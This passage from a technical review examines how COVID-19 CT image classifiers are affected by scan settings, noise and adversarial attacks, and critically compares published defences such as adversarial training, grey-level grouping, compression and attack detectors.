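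The model scored slightly less than that. Its F1 score for healthy people was 3.0, so the claim doesn't hold.

Of the other two models, TRADES labelled nearly everyone healthy. Labelling everyone healthy would score 22.9%. The model with standard adversarial training graded about 48% of the people who were not critically ill as critical, although MosMedData has only two critical cases. The two models' lower scores therefore reflect which grade each network tended to assign more than how much disease it could detect. If most people in MosMedData had been healthy, TRADES would have scored highest.

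No classifier could have done well on this test, because the mediastinal window makes ground glass, the main sign of early disease, as black as healthy lung. A radiologist would spot this severe change at once, and software that has the HU values can avoid it by always applying the window used in training.

Researchers also use different windows for the lungs. Di Piazza, Lazarus and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Spectral Graph Representation Learning for Multi-label Abnormality Analysis*, for example, map the range from −1000 to 200 HU onto the grey scale for a network that detects chest abnormalities. Ground glass at −600 HU then has a grey level of 85. In the common lung window, from −1350 to 150 HU, 85 is the grey level of healthy lung. If a network were trained with the common window and used with the other, ground glass would therefore have the brightness it had learned to associate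 with healthy lung. Researchers who train on figures from articles, as in COVID-CT, cannot rule out such a mismatch because the windows are unknown.

### Dose, kernel and slice thickness in COVID-19 studies

A controlled test would run one trained classifier on scans of the same patients that differ in a single setting. No published study appears to have done this with a COVID-19 classifier for dose, kernel or slice thickness, though several have come close.

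The best evidence is about kernels and comes from lesion segmentation. Shimovolos, Shushko and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation to CT Reconstruction Kernels by Enforcing Cross-domain Feature Maps Consistency*, trained a U-Net on scans made with smooth kernels and tested it on scans made with sharp ones. They compared its outlines with the experts' using the Dice score, which ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. The network scored 0.56.

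This score alone doesn't show how much harm the kernel did, since the two groups of scans came from different people. The researchers therefore also used pairs of images reconstructed from the same raw data with two different kernels. Only the kernel differed within each pair, yet the network's outlines on the two images had a Dice score of only 0.46. For outlines of equal size, that means less than half of each lay inside the other.

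They then added a penalty during training for any difference between the network's internal responses to the two images in a pair. This made the network much more consistent, raising agreement between the outlines to 0.80, but only somewhat more accurate, with the score against the experts rising to just 0.64. It is unclear whether differences between paired images would affect a classifier as much. An outline can shift a lot while the network still detects some disease, but a classifier that relies on texture could also reverse its answer.

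Other studies have made suitable images without testing a classifier on them. For *A patient-specific approach for quantitative and automatic analysis of computed tomography images* (2021), researchers reconstructed the raw data from 20 CT studies at thicknesses of 1, 3 and 5 mm, with a sharp and a smooth kernel. They were developing a way to measure lung disease, which they then applied to COVID-19 patients. The same design would work for testing a classifier, but it needs raw data, which hospitals usually keep only briefly.

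The work on dose has concentrated on image quality and on radiologists:

- *Quantitative analysis of image quality in low-dose CT imaging for Covid-19 patients* (2021) simulates doses as low as 10% of the standard one and measures noise and bias.
- For *Ultra-low-dose chest CT imaging of COVID-19 patients*, researchers lowered the dose by up to 89%, which should roughly triple the noise. Radiologists rated the full-dose images 4.72 out of 5 and the ultra-low-dose images 2.78.
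- Zarei, Jalli and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Ultra-Low-Dose Chest Computed Tomography Images in Detecting Lung Lesions*, scanned 273 people with suspected COVID-19 twice in succession, once at the routine dose and once at an ultra-low dose. Two radiologists read the images.

Paired scans like those from Zarei and colleagues in Shiraz would be ideal for testing a classifier because they contain real rather than simulated low-dose noise. Researchers would only have to run the classifier on both scans of each person and count how often the classification changed.

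More recent COVID-19 work treats scan settings as one of several reasons a classifier performs worse at another hospital. *Multi Source COVID-19 Detection via Kernel-Density-based Slice Sampling* (2025), which describes a method for a competition with scans from four medical centres, attributes the drop to differences in scanner model, kernel, slice spacing and patient population. Because these factors all differ between hospitals at once, comparing centres can't show how much each one contributes to the drop.

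### Noise and dose on other CT tasks

The most direct experiment on scanner noise comes from Peng and colleagues, who used real repeated scans. Their network labels a CT slice as head and neck, chest, abdomen and pelvis, or legs and feet. This task is much easier than detecting COVID-19, and the network's average F1 score was 99.7%. The researchers then scanned one slice of a phantom in each region 150 times at 200 mAs, a common setting for high-quality scans in their clinic, and 150 times at 25 mAs, the lowest their scanner allowed.

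At 200 mAs, the network mislabelled the chest slice in 2 of 150 scans. At 25 mAs, it mislabelled the slice as abdomen and pelvis in 86 of 150 scans (57.3%). The scans at each dose differed only in random noise. The abdominal slice's label never changed, even at the low dose, which suggests that the chest slice lay near the network's decision boundary and the abdominal slice lay far from it.

The researchers also simulated the noise, using the grain and unevenness they had measured in the phantom. The simulation gave 59.6% for the chest at 25 mAs, close to the real result. Simulated noise with a realistic texture can therefore replace repeated scans, which would be unethical to perform on patients.

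Peng and colleagues next trained the network 100 times on the same images and settings, varying only the randomness of training. All the versions were accurate on ordinary test images. At 25 mAs, noise changed some answers from 14 versions but none from the other 86. Networks with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in sensitivity to noise, so testing one trained COVID-19 classifier shows little about others of the same design.

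The experiment used only one phantom, one slice per region and a small network with three convolutional layers. Peng and colleagues note that this network may rely on the size and shape of the body, which would be of little use for finding lesions. They also describe their group's earlier work on lung nodules, a task closer to COVID-19 diagnosis, in which simulated CT noise also changed a classifier's answers. That simulation covered only a small patch and ignored how noise varies across the image.

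Other networks have been less sensitive to noise. In *Assessing Robustness to Noise*, Hooper, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) tested a network that sorts head CT scans by urgency. Cutting the tube current to a sixteenth, which should quadruple the noise, lowered its AUC by only 0.65%. Cutting the number of X-ray views per rotation to an eighth lowered it by 0.22%.

Di Piazza and colleagues found something similar with networks trained on chest CT scans from more than 21,000 people to recognise 18 abnormalities. Performance was stable under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.025 and fell somewhat at higher levels, up to 0.07. If they added the noise after scaling the image to a range of 0 to 1, these levels equal 30 HU and 84 HU. Moving the whole volume up or down by up to 30 slices did not affect performance. But the noise was simple, with no grain and no shift in HU values.

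Small average losses can still matter for nodules that score near a cut-off. *Influence of CT dose reduction on AI-driven malignancy estimation* tested a network that scores the cancer risk of lung nodules. Of 196 proven cancers, 114 (58%) scored above the threshold for a high-risk finding on the original scans. At a simulated 5% of the original dose, about 12 fewer did (52%).

Most COVID-19 classifiers use low-resolution images, which might protect them from noise to some extent. *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence*, which studied chest X-rays rather than CT, reports that simulated dose cuts had very small effects, significant in 6 of 28 cases. The researchers think this is probably because shrinking the images removed much of the noise. Resizing should protect CT classifiers too, though less completely.

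### Slice thickness and kernels on other CT tasks

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) directly compared the effects of dose and slice thickness on a publicly available network that finds lung nodules. The network was tested without further training on 21 scans containing 126 nodules, each marked by at least three radiologists.

| Condition | Nodules found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Original scan | 57 of 126 | 45.2% |
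| "50% dose" | 53 of 126 | 42.1% |
| "25% dose" | 52 of 126 | 41.3% |
| 3 mm slices | 52 of 126 | 41.3% |
| 5 mm slices | 33 of 126 | 26.2% |

Only the 5 mm slices made a large difference. Soliman's explanation is that the added noise averages to zero and leaves the structure of the image intact, while thick slices blend small nodules with the surrounding air. The paper is inconsistent about whether "25% dose" means a quarter of the original dose or a reduction of a quarter. The noise would double in the first case but rise by only about 15% in the second. The simulation is also simple, and Soliman acknowledges that it doesn't reproduce the texture of real low-dose noise.

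By contrast, in another nodule study, *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, changing the slice thickness made no substantial difference to an AI system for lung cancer screening, while changing the kernel affected its sensitivity but not its specificity. The two studies may have used different ranges of thickness, networks and nodules, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. Together they suggest that the effect of thickness depends on the system.

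Neither result transfers easily to COVID-19. A nodule a few millimetres across may occupy a single 5 mm slice, whereas the patches in COVID-19 pneumonia often extend over several centimetres. Thick slices will probably hide fewer of these patches than nodules, except in mild disease. Texture changes could matter more, since ground glass is a subtle change in texture and density.

Work by Zhao and colleagues suggests how much texture can matter. They reconstructed the scans of 183 people in six ways, with two kernels and three strengths of a noise-reducing algorithm, and used a network to tell invasive lung cancers from earlier stages. They trained one version on all six kinds of image together and tested it on the same 44 nodules in each. Its AUC ranged from 0.763 to 0.928 depending on the reconstruction, and 6 of the 15 pairwise differences were statistically significant. With only 44 nodules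 the individual values are uncertain, but the nodules were the same every time, and training on all six reconstructions did not make the network perform equally well on all of them.

### Does cleaning the image first help?

If noise causes errors, one possible remedy is to remove it before classification. *A novel CT image de-noising and fusion based deep learning network* (Khan, Ullah and colleagues, 2023) describes a COVID-19 system that does this. A filter first looks for corrupted pixels and replaces them with values estimated from their uncorrupted neighbours. Several standard networks then classify the cleaned image, and the system takes a majority vote.

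The filter did better than two older ones on measures of image quality, even when noise had corrupted 80% of the pixels. But much of the test used impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels nearly black or white, whereas CT reconstruction spreads each error from photon noise over many pixels. The results also don't compare the same networks with and without the filter, so they can't show whether cleaning the images improved the diagnosis. The printed formula for accuracy is also wrong. It divides TP + FN, the number of images that really show COVID-19, by the total, which would give every classifier the same score. This may be only a misprint, but it makes the reported performance harder to trust.

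An experiment on another CT task did compare a classifier's results with and without denoising, and denoising mostly made them worse. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra—Bearing NCCT Slice Classification* (Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou, 2026) used head CT slices from stroke patients. The network had to rank slices with visible damage above those without. The researchers added Poisson noise at five values of λ, using the same formula as the shot noise above, and ran a fixed classifier with and without a denoising network in front of it. Average precision measures the quality of the ranking, and a random order would score about 0.30 here.

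| λ (smaller means noisier) | Without denoising | With denoising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.694 | 0.788 |
| 5 | 0.887 | 0.797 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.583 |
| 20 | 0.901 | 0.520 |
| 40 | 0.881 | 0.509 |

Denoising helped only with the noisiest images. At a λ of 40, the denoised images were closest to the originals by the usual measures of quality, but the ranking was worst. Khan and colleagues' gains in image quality are therefore weak evidence that their classifiers benefited.

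The comparison is limited because the test set came from only 10 patients and the fixed classifier's training data are unknown. Ghosal and colleagues therefore trained new networks from scratch on noisy images. These averaged 0.861 over the five settings without a denoiser and 0.840 with one, a difference small enough to be chance. The networks without a denoiser scored between 0.858 and 0.863 at every noise level, so after training on noisy images, the amount of noise barely affected their scores, at least for this simple kind of noise.

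Peng and colleagues also had some success with noisy training images. In each round, they expanded the training set with the simulated noisy slices that had changed their network's answer. The share of changed answers for the chest at 25 mAs fell from 57.3% to 15.3% after one round and to zero after two. However, they tested the network on the same phantom slices, so the result shows little about how it would perform on new patients.

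### Random and aimed changes together

The corruption experiment by Xiang and colleagues also allows a comparison between random and adversarial changes on the same COVID-19 networks. They ran a ten-step PGD attack with an ε of 8/255 on both the unaltered and the corrupted images. These are the error rates for shot noise.

| Model | Neither | Shot noise only | Attack only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
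| Xiang and colleagues' method | 7.0% | 10.4% | 14.1% | 33.8% |
| AWP | 9.5% | 16.9% | 22.1% | 41.8% |

The attack harmed both models more than the noise did, even though they had been trained to resist exactly this kind of attack. The gap would be much wider on an undefended network, since an adversarial change smaller than ordinary scanner noise was enough to make VGG16 fail.

The last column is more surprising. For the new method, noise alone added 3.4 percentage points to the error rate and the attack alone added 7.1. If the two effects simply added up, the error rate with both would be about 17%, but it was 33.8%. Noise probably moves many images closer to the decision boundary without pushing them across, so the attack needs a smaller change to misclassify them. A classifier tested only on clean images may therefore be easier to attack on noisy scans than its test results suggest.

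Photon noise differs from scan to scan, so a second scan of the same person could easily be classified differently, as the phantom's chest slice was at 25 mAs. The kernel and slice thickness, however, stay the same for every patient scanned with a given protocol. If a classifier handles either setting badly, its errors will be in the same direction, and repeating the scan with the same settings will not reveal them.

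## Do the proposed defences work?

Researchers have tried to protect COVID-19 classifiers by training them on attacked images, processing images before classification, and rejecting images that look altered. Most of these researchers report high accuracy under attack, but that accuracy depends as much on the attack as on the defence, because a weak attack can make a vulnerable classifier look robust.

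### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the network learns from images that an attack has altered, with their correct labels attached. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of J(θ, x′, y) over all x′ with |x′ − x| ≤ ε ].

The maximum is the attack, which searches for the altered image with the highest loss inside the limit ε. The minimum is the parameter update, which adjusts the network's parameters θ, as in ordinary training, to lower the loss on those altered images. For each batch of images, the software runs an attack such as PGD for perhaps ten steps, then updates the parameters once. The attack needs ten gradient computations and the update needs one, so this takes about eleven times as much computing as ordinary training.

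PGD only approximates the true maximum of the loss, so adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness. It also prepares the network only for changes up to the ε used in training. Li and Liu proposed retraining their COVID-19 network on FGSM images but reported no accuracy for the retrained network.

Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean images. TRADES makes the trade-off explicit by splitting the objective into two terms:

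J(θ, x, y) + β × maximum of KL(f(x), f(x′)) over all x′ with |x′ − x| ≤ ε.

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs for the clean image, f(x), and the altered one, f(x′), using the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the altered one, the first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. With β at 1 the total is about 0.33, and with β at 6 it is about 1.5, nearly all of it from the penalty. A network that gave every image the same probabilities would have a penalty of zero, so a very large β favours a stable classifier over an accurate one.

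Xiang and colleagues compared standard adversarial training with TRADES on the Brazilian dataset using Visformer-Tiny, a small network that combines convolutional and attention layers. Standard adversarial training was more accurate under a strong attack (79.3% versus 74.3%), but TRADES was more accurate on clean images (88.7% versus 84.5%). With a second network, DeiT-Tiny, TRADES did slightly better on both measures, so which method does better also depends on the network.

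### Contour Attention Preserving

Xiang and colleagues propose Contour Attention Preserving (CAP), which adds three things to TRADES. It is meant to make the network focus on the lungs, because some of their other models had responded to the spine.

The first addition is a filter that smooths the image but keeps strong edges. In each window of 5 × 5 pixels, it replaces a pixel x with roughly

a × x + (1 − a) × (average of the window), where a = variance / (variance + 0.003).

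If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 30 HU in healthy lung has a standard deviation of 0.02 in a lung display window and a variance of 0.0004. The filter's coefficient *a* is then about 0.12, so the filter removes most of the noise. Where the filter's window straddles the chest wall, half of its pixels are lung at −850 HU and half are muscle at 50 HU. The variance there is 0.09 and *a* is 0.97, so the edge barely changes. The filtered image shows the lung's outline with little texture inside. The filter also partly destroys ground glass, so the researchers did not simply add the filtered images to the training set.

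The training method uses the filtered images indirectly, to add noise to the network's attention weights. Attention layers determine how much each patch of the image draws on every other patch. At each training step, the software makes a copy of the network and gives it the original and the filtered image. It uses the copy's errors, and the difference between its two outputs, to calculate a direction in which to shift the attention weights. It then shifts the real network's weights by about a ten-thousandth of their overall size or less, computes the training update with the shift in place, and removes the shift. The method also uses the filtered image to soften the training label slightly.

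The third addition is a second measure of difference. TRADES uses the KL divergence both to guide the attack and to penalise the network. CAP keeps it for the attack but penalises the network with squared error, the sum of squared differences between probabilities. The researchers' reason for not using squared error in the attack is that it flattens out when a probability is close to 0 or 1, which leaves the attack almost no gradient to follow.

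The table gives accuracies for Visformer. The attacks used an ε of 8/255. Friendly adversarial training (FAT) stops the training attack once it has fooled the network. SCORE uses squared error for both the attack and the penalty. The last column averages accuracy over four sets of attacked images from other countries.

| Training method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | PGD, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
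| Standard adversarial training | 84.5% | 79.3% | 79.3% | 45.4% |
| TRADES | 88.7% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 46.6% |
| AWP | 90.5% | 77.9% | 76.3% | 46.4% |
| FAT | 92.8% | 81.1% | 80.9% | 43.2% |
| SCORE | 84.5% | 41.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
| CAP | 93.0% | 85.9% | 85.9% | 49.6% |

CAP had the best results in every column except clean accuracy, where AVmixup (not shown here) reached 93.2%. On MosMedData's five severity grades, a five-step attack lowered CAP's accuracy from 93.3% to 85.6% and TRADES's from 94.3% to 79.7%. Always answering "mild" on that dataset would give an accuracy of about 62%.

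Most of the gain seems to come from the change of distance measure. When Xiang and colleagues made only that change to TRADES, it reached 92.0% accuracy on clean images and 84.3% under PGD. All the accuracies are consistent with a test set of 497 images, so the filter and the attention noise together add about 5 correct classifications on clean images and 8 under attack.

In one of the paper's tables, CAP with the KL divergence in both places scores 58.4% under PGD, but what should be the same model scores 83.5% in another table, which removes the components one at a time. The effect of the attack's distance measure is also hard to explain. In a two-class task, both measures grow whenever the probability moves away from its starting value, and PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the two should produce nearly identical attacks unless rounding reduces the gradient to zero. Yet swapping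 one for the other inside the training attack lowered the adversarial accuracy of TRADES from 84.3% to 41.9%. Numerical details or chance differences between training runs may explain part of the ranking.

### The same patients, and other countries

Xiang and colleagues divided the Brazilian images 8:2 into training and test sets. Neither their paper nor Quinn777's code page on GitHub mentions keeping each person's slices together. If the split was random, nearly everyone has slices in both sets.

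This leakage can raise adversarial accuracy as well as clean accuracy. Adversarial training trains the network to give the same answer for a training slice and for every image within ε of it. A test slice taken a few millimetres away in the same person is often similar enough to benefit from that training. The 85.9% may therefore partly measure how well the network classifies attacked images of people whose other slices were in the training set.

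On the images from other countries, which are a harder test, CAP kept an average accuracy of only 49.6%. These images come from public collections and are grouped into China, Russia, Iran and a mixed set. The paper's text gives 874 images with COVID-19 and 873 without, but one of its tables lists 4,577 images. The reported accuracies are consistent with groups of 746, 352, 210 and 439 images, which add up to the 1,747 in the text. By that count, CAP labelled 856 images correctly, or 49.0%, while always giving the same answer would score about 50%.

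It's unclear whether the attack or the change of hospital caused that result, because the researchers don't report CAP's accuracy on these images before the attack. If CAP scored 90% on the clean versions, its robustness didn't carry over to new scanners and patients. If it scored 55%, the network had hardly learned to recognise COVID-19 outside its own dataset, and a defence had little accuracy to protect. Running the published code on the unattacked images would show which explanation is correct.

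### How strong were the attacks?

SCORE's measured robustness depended heavily on the attack used to test it. It classified 208 of the 497 images correctly (41.9%) under ten-step PGD, but only 77 (15.5%) under AutoAttack, a stronger attack.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and a third searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients. It alters random squares of the image and keeps the changes that raise the loss, so it can still fool a network whose gradients mislead PGD.

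CAP gave 427 correct answers under PGD, PGD with momentum, and AutoAttack alike. This is a good sign, because AutoAttack is stronger than the other two but caused no more errors. However, the researchers may have run a reduced version of AutoAttack. The caption of the results table describes all the attacks as running for 10 iterations, while AutoAttack normally uses 100 steps for its gradient attacks and up to 5,000 queries for its Square attack. One of its components also normally needs a third-highest class score, which a two-class network doesn't have. The main text does not explain how the researchers handled this.

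*Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) reports a longer attack on the same Brazilian images. The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks and attacked them twice with 100 steps of PGD, using a different loss each time. They limited the total size of the change (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) instead of the change at each pixel. If an attack spreads a total of 1 evenly over 50,176 pixels, each pixel changes by 1/224, or 1.1 grey levels. A change of 8/255 at every pixel has a total size of 7. An attack with a limit on the total can do more harm than this conversion suggests, because it can concentrate the change on the most influential pixels.

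| Training | Clean | Size 1 | Size 5 | Size 10 | Size 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, size 10 | 93.5% | 92.3% | 83.5% | 53.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, size 20 | 95.3% | 25.5% | 21.5% | 22.5% | 3.0% |
| IMA | 91.3% | 90.3% | 83.3% | 57.0% | 0% |
| TRADES | 97.3% | 12.8% | 11.0% | 19.8% | 48.8% |

Adversarial training clearly helped here. The ordinary network misclassified nearly every image at perturbation size 1, while the network trained at size 10 lost only about one percentage point of accuracy. At size 5, which is nearly six grey levels per pixel if spread evenly, the adversarially trained network classified more than four in five images correctly. Its accuracy on clean images was about two percentage points lower than the ordinary network's.

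Protection depended heavily on the size of the changes used in adversarial training. Training at size 20 gave almost no protection, even against changes of size 1. IMA instead gives each training image its own margin, which starts small, grows a little in every round until the attack reaches the decision boundary, and then shrinks again. In this test IMA did better than ordinary adversarial training at size 10 only against attacks of size 10. But the margins it estimated suggested that 10 was a good training size, which saves a search through many values.

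The TRADES row can't be an accurate measure of robustness. Every change allowed at size 3 is also allowed at size 30, so a network can't be more robust at size 30 than at size 3. TRADES scored 10.3% at size 3, so its true accuracy at size 30 is at most 10.3%, and the reported 48.8% means the attack was failing. The network trained adversarially at size 30 had the same problem, with accuracy rising from 1.5% at size 3 to 23.0% at size 30. The likely cause is gradient masking. For IMA, the researchers also ran an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, and found no sign of masking.

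They picked the 400 test images at random from each class and do not mention patients, so these results probably share the leakage problem. None of the test images came from other hospitals.

### Adversarial training on other images

The most recent CT evidence, from June 2026, uses scans of a phantom, a block of plastic containing small cylinders. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* tests a network that looks for these cylinders, which measure 3 to 7 mm and have a contrast of 45 or 55 HU. Several rounds of creating altered images in advance and retraining the network on them did not make it more robust. Creating new altered images at every training step did help. The images have to keep changing because a pattern that fools one version of the network may not fool the next.

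A Carlini-Wagner attack changed the network's confidence score in 52% of cases before this training and in 7% afterwards. The network's ability to find the cylinders, which the researchers compared with that of human observers, did not measurably decline. A one-step attack had almost no success up to an ε of 0.01 but still succeeded in about 60% of cases at an ε of around 0.1.

The fall in the Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate from 52% to 7% is weaker evidence for the defence than it looks, because the attack may already have been working poorly. The attack has no fixed limit on how much it changes the image, so it should succeed nearly every time against an undefended network. It succeeded only 52% of the time, while the one-step attack reached 75%. The network produces a single score, which the software sorts into four grades, and this may have made it harder for the attack to find a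 change that worked. The researchers did not report tests with PGD or AutoAttack.

Hirano and colleagues tried a similar defence on COVID-Net, using chest X-rays. They retrained the smaller of their two networks on images carrying universal patterns. After five rounds, it classified normal and COVID-19 images almost perfectly, even with new patterns added. But it still misclassified 45% of the pneumonia images under an untargeted pattern at 2% strength, and labelled 15% of them as COVID-19 under a targeted pattern at 1%. An average accuracy would have hidden that nearly all the remaining errors were on pneumonia images.

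### Grouping the grey levels

Tripathi and Mishra changed the image instead of the training method. Their fuzzy unique image transformation replaces each pixel's grey level with the number of the group in which the pixel has the highest membership. Membership in a group is 1 at the group's central grey level and falls linearly to 0 on either side. Their worked example has 12 groups, with centres about 20 grey levels apart. A pixel at 78 is in group 4 and stays there after an attack moves it to 81. The network receives these group numbers in both training and testing.

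Grouping pixel values is meant to remove small changes that stay within a group. Tripathi and Mishra also argue that attacks work by increasing the number of different pixel values in an image, and that grouping prevents this. Their own example doesn't support that account of how attacks work, because its nine pixels have nine different values before the attack and eight afterwards.

The "fuzzy" part has little effect either. The software keeps only the group number and discards the membership values, so using evenly spaced triangles has the same effect as rounding each pixel to the nearest centre. For comparison, the researchers tested plain grouping, which divides the grey level by 32 and rounds down. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CT.

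| Attack | Largest change, grey levels | Same change in fuzzy groups | Fuzzy grouping | Plain grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 88.3% | 88.0% |
| FGSM | 2 | 0.1 | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| BIM | 8 | 0.4 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| PGD | 77 | 3.8 | 86.1% | 86.0% |

Accuracy hardly changes between an attack of 2 grey levels and one of 77. If the PGD attack had used its full limit of 0.3, nearly every pixel would have moved by three or four groups, and grouping could not have removed the change. A change that large could also erase the disease from the image. Healthy lung and ground glass differ by only about 43 grey levels in a lung window, so shifting each by 22 levels can make them the same shade, and shifting each by 77 can reverse which is brighter. No classifier that relies on the brightness of the lesions could keep 86% accuracy against the worst such change.

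The more likely explanation is that the PGD attack was weak. It left the undefended ResNet-18 with 48% accuracy, while the much smaller BIM attack left it with 8%. The highest accuracy in the defended results also comes from this PGD attack, which showed the clearest signs of failure.

The BIM result matters more because that attack did work on the undefended networks. In principle, though, grouping grey levels doesn't cancel it. If grey levels are spread evenly within groups 20 levels wide, a change of 8 levels moves about 40% of pixels into the next group. Each of those pixels then changes by 20 levels, so the average change is 0.4 × 20 = 8 levels, the same as before grouping. In a linear approximation of the network, a change designed to mislead it would therefore keep most of its effect.

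### Attacks that account for the defence

Accuracy under BIM may have stayed at 85% partly because of how the researchers computed the attack. Grouping turns the smooth scale of grey levels into steps. A tiny change to a pixel leaves its group number unchanged unless the pixel is right at the edge of a step, so the gradient through the grouping is zero almost everywhere. This is a form of gradient masking built into the design, and it gives an attack that uses the gradient no direction for changing the pixels, even though a slightly larger change would alter the classifier's answer.

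An adaptive attack avoids the problem by taking the defence into account. The attacker still runs the image through the grouping to get the network's output, but replaces the staircase with a straight line when computing the gradient. The line has the same overall slope, so the gradient correctly shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken. The attacker can also use an attack like Square, which doesn't need gradients.

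Tripathi and Mishra do not state which network they used to compute the gradients, or whether the computation included the grouping. If it had, FGSM would have left almost every image unchanged, and accuracy would have stayed at the clean value of 88.3%. Accuracy fell to 86.0%, so the images probably did change. The researchers may have computed the attacks on the undefended network and then given the altered images to the defended one. This would be a transfer attack, which usually does less harm. They say they aim to defend against white-box attacks, but they report no test against an attacker who knows about the grouping.

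A white-box attack needs less adjustment against adversarial training, because the defence is entirely in the network's parameters, which the attack already takes into account. The results for CAP and IMA are therefore more informative than those for grouping, if the attacks were strong enough. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that other researchers have shown many earlier defences to be ineffective, and that adversarial training remains a general and effective strategy.

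### Compression and added noise

JPEG compression can also act as a filter against attacks. It converts each block of 8 × 8 pixels into a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, using much larger steps for the fine ones. In JPEG's standard table for medium quality, the rounding step is 16 for the average brightness of a block and 99 for the finest pattern. A change of 2 grey levels at every pixel of a block has a total strength of 16 on this scale. JPEG will usually round this change away if it alternates from pixel to pixel, but will preserve it if it brightens the whole block evenly.

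JPEG compression removes fine-grained patterns but lets smooth ones through, so an attacker can choose a smooth one. Qi and colleagues' attack on COVID-19 segmentation produced much smoother patterns than FGSM. JPEG rounding is also a step function with a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient attacks can fail against it even when the classifier is still vulnerable. Compression also removes fine detail from the lungs, which may affect the faint texture of ground-glass opacities.

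Researchers have combined JPEG compression with adversarial training in COVID-19 classifiers for X-ray and CT images, and these classifiers kept high accuracy under FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks. In their standard forms, these attacks do not take the compression into account. Testing each component separately, under an attack that does, would show whether compression adds anything to adversarial training.

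Haque, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Threats to medical diagnosis systems*, combined adversarial training with Gaussian noise and varied ε during training. FGSM had lowered the accuracy of their VGG-16 from 95.1% to 10.0%, and that of their DenseNet-121 from 96.5% to 10.1%. The defence raised accuracy on adversarial images to more than 92%. The abstract refers to diagnosis from X-rays and CT scans, but the only dataset in the data statement is COVIDx, a collection of chest X-rays, so the result is probably not evidence about CT.

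FGSM is the only attack that Haque and colleagues name in their abstract. A network trained on one-step attacks can learn to resist them but remain vulnerable to attacks with more steps. In Xiang and colleagues' CT experiments, a DeiT network trained with FAST, a method that uses a single attack step to save time, kept 60.4% accuracy under FGSM, 39.4% under ten-step PGD and 23.5% under AutoAttack. The effect was smaller on Visformer, where accuracy with the same method fell from 81.5% to 72.4%. A score of 92% under FGSM could therefore come with a much lower one under PGD.

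### Detecting altered images

A hospital could try to detect altered images and send them to a radiologist, instead of trying to classify them correctly. The CT evidence for this comes from lung cancer. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) trained a VGG16 network to separate malignant from benign lung nodules. PGD with an ε of 0.004, about one grey level, lowered its accuracy from 75.4% to 25.6%. They then trained five detectors on a mixture of original and BIM-altered images.

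The best detector, a ResNet-50, distinguished altered CT images from originals with 100% accuracy for PGD attacks at an ε of 0.004 and 99.2% accuracy for BIM attacks. A simpler method, a random forest using features from another network, reached 90.6% and 81.2% respectively. Detectors can do this well because the attack leaves a regular pattern that radiologists can't see but another network can learn. The three attacks tested, FGSM, BIM and PGD, work in similar ways, so a detector trained on one had a good chance of recognising the others.

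Joel and colleagues also compared detection with adversarial training on the CT nodules, using a test set in which half the images carried a BIM attack. The undefended network's accuracy was 50.6%. Detection raised this to 75.6%, adversarial training to 75.8%, and both together to 77.6%. The figures for detection and adversarial training measure different things. After adversarial training, the network diagnoses every image, including the altered ones. Detection software discards the images it flags, so the people scanned get no answer from the classifier, and it calculates accuracy on the rest, with a penalty for wrongly discarded originals.

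A detector also raises false alarms. If the 0.8% error rate under BIM were the same for altered and unaltered images, the detector would flag about 8 in every 1,000 unaltered scans, and in a hospital where nobody tampers with images, all of its alarms would be false.

Very small changes are harder to detect. A detector trained on them learned poorly because the altered and original images were too alike. The researchers consider this tolerable because small changes also do less harm to the classifier. That argument is less reassuring for COVID-19, where the most fragile classifiers failed at changes smaller than the smallest one in the main detection results.

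The detector is also a neural network, so it has gradients that an attacker could use. An attacker who knows about the detector can mount an adaptive attack, looking for a change that both raises the classifier's loss and makes the detector label the image as original. Joel and colleagues aimed all their attacks at the classifier alone, so their results apply to an attacker who doesn't know that the detector exists.

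## What would these errors mean for patients and hospitals?

A wrong classification harms a patient only if someone acts on it, so the consequences of an error depend on how a hospital uses the software. In 2020, researchers proposed three main uses for COVID-19 CT classifiers.

### Screening, triage and second reading

In screening, a hospital scans everyone who arrives, including people without symptoms, and isolates those whom the software flags. In triage, it scans people with suspected COVID-19 and uses the software's output to decide where they wait for their RT-PCR result. *Vulnerability in Deep Transfer Learning Models to Adversarial Fast Gradient Sign Attack* describes a version of triage in which patients wait at home if their images and clinical condition look normal, while the hospital may admit those with abnormal images. As a second reader, the software classifies a scan that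 a radiologist also reads.

| Use | Cost of a false negative | Cost of a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | An infectious person joins an ordinary ward, or goes home and doesn't isolate | An uninfected person goes into isolation and needs a test |
| Triage | The same, until the PCR result arrives | Isolation until the PCR result arrives, perhaps beside infected patients |
| Second reader | The radiologist may feel reassured and miss the disease too | The radiologist spends time on a second look, or changes a correct diagnosis |

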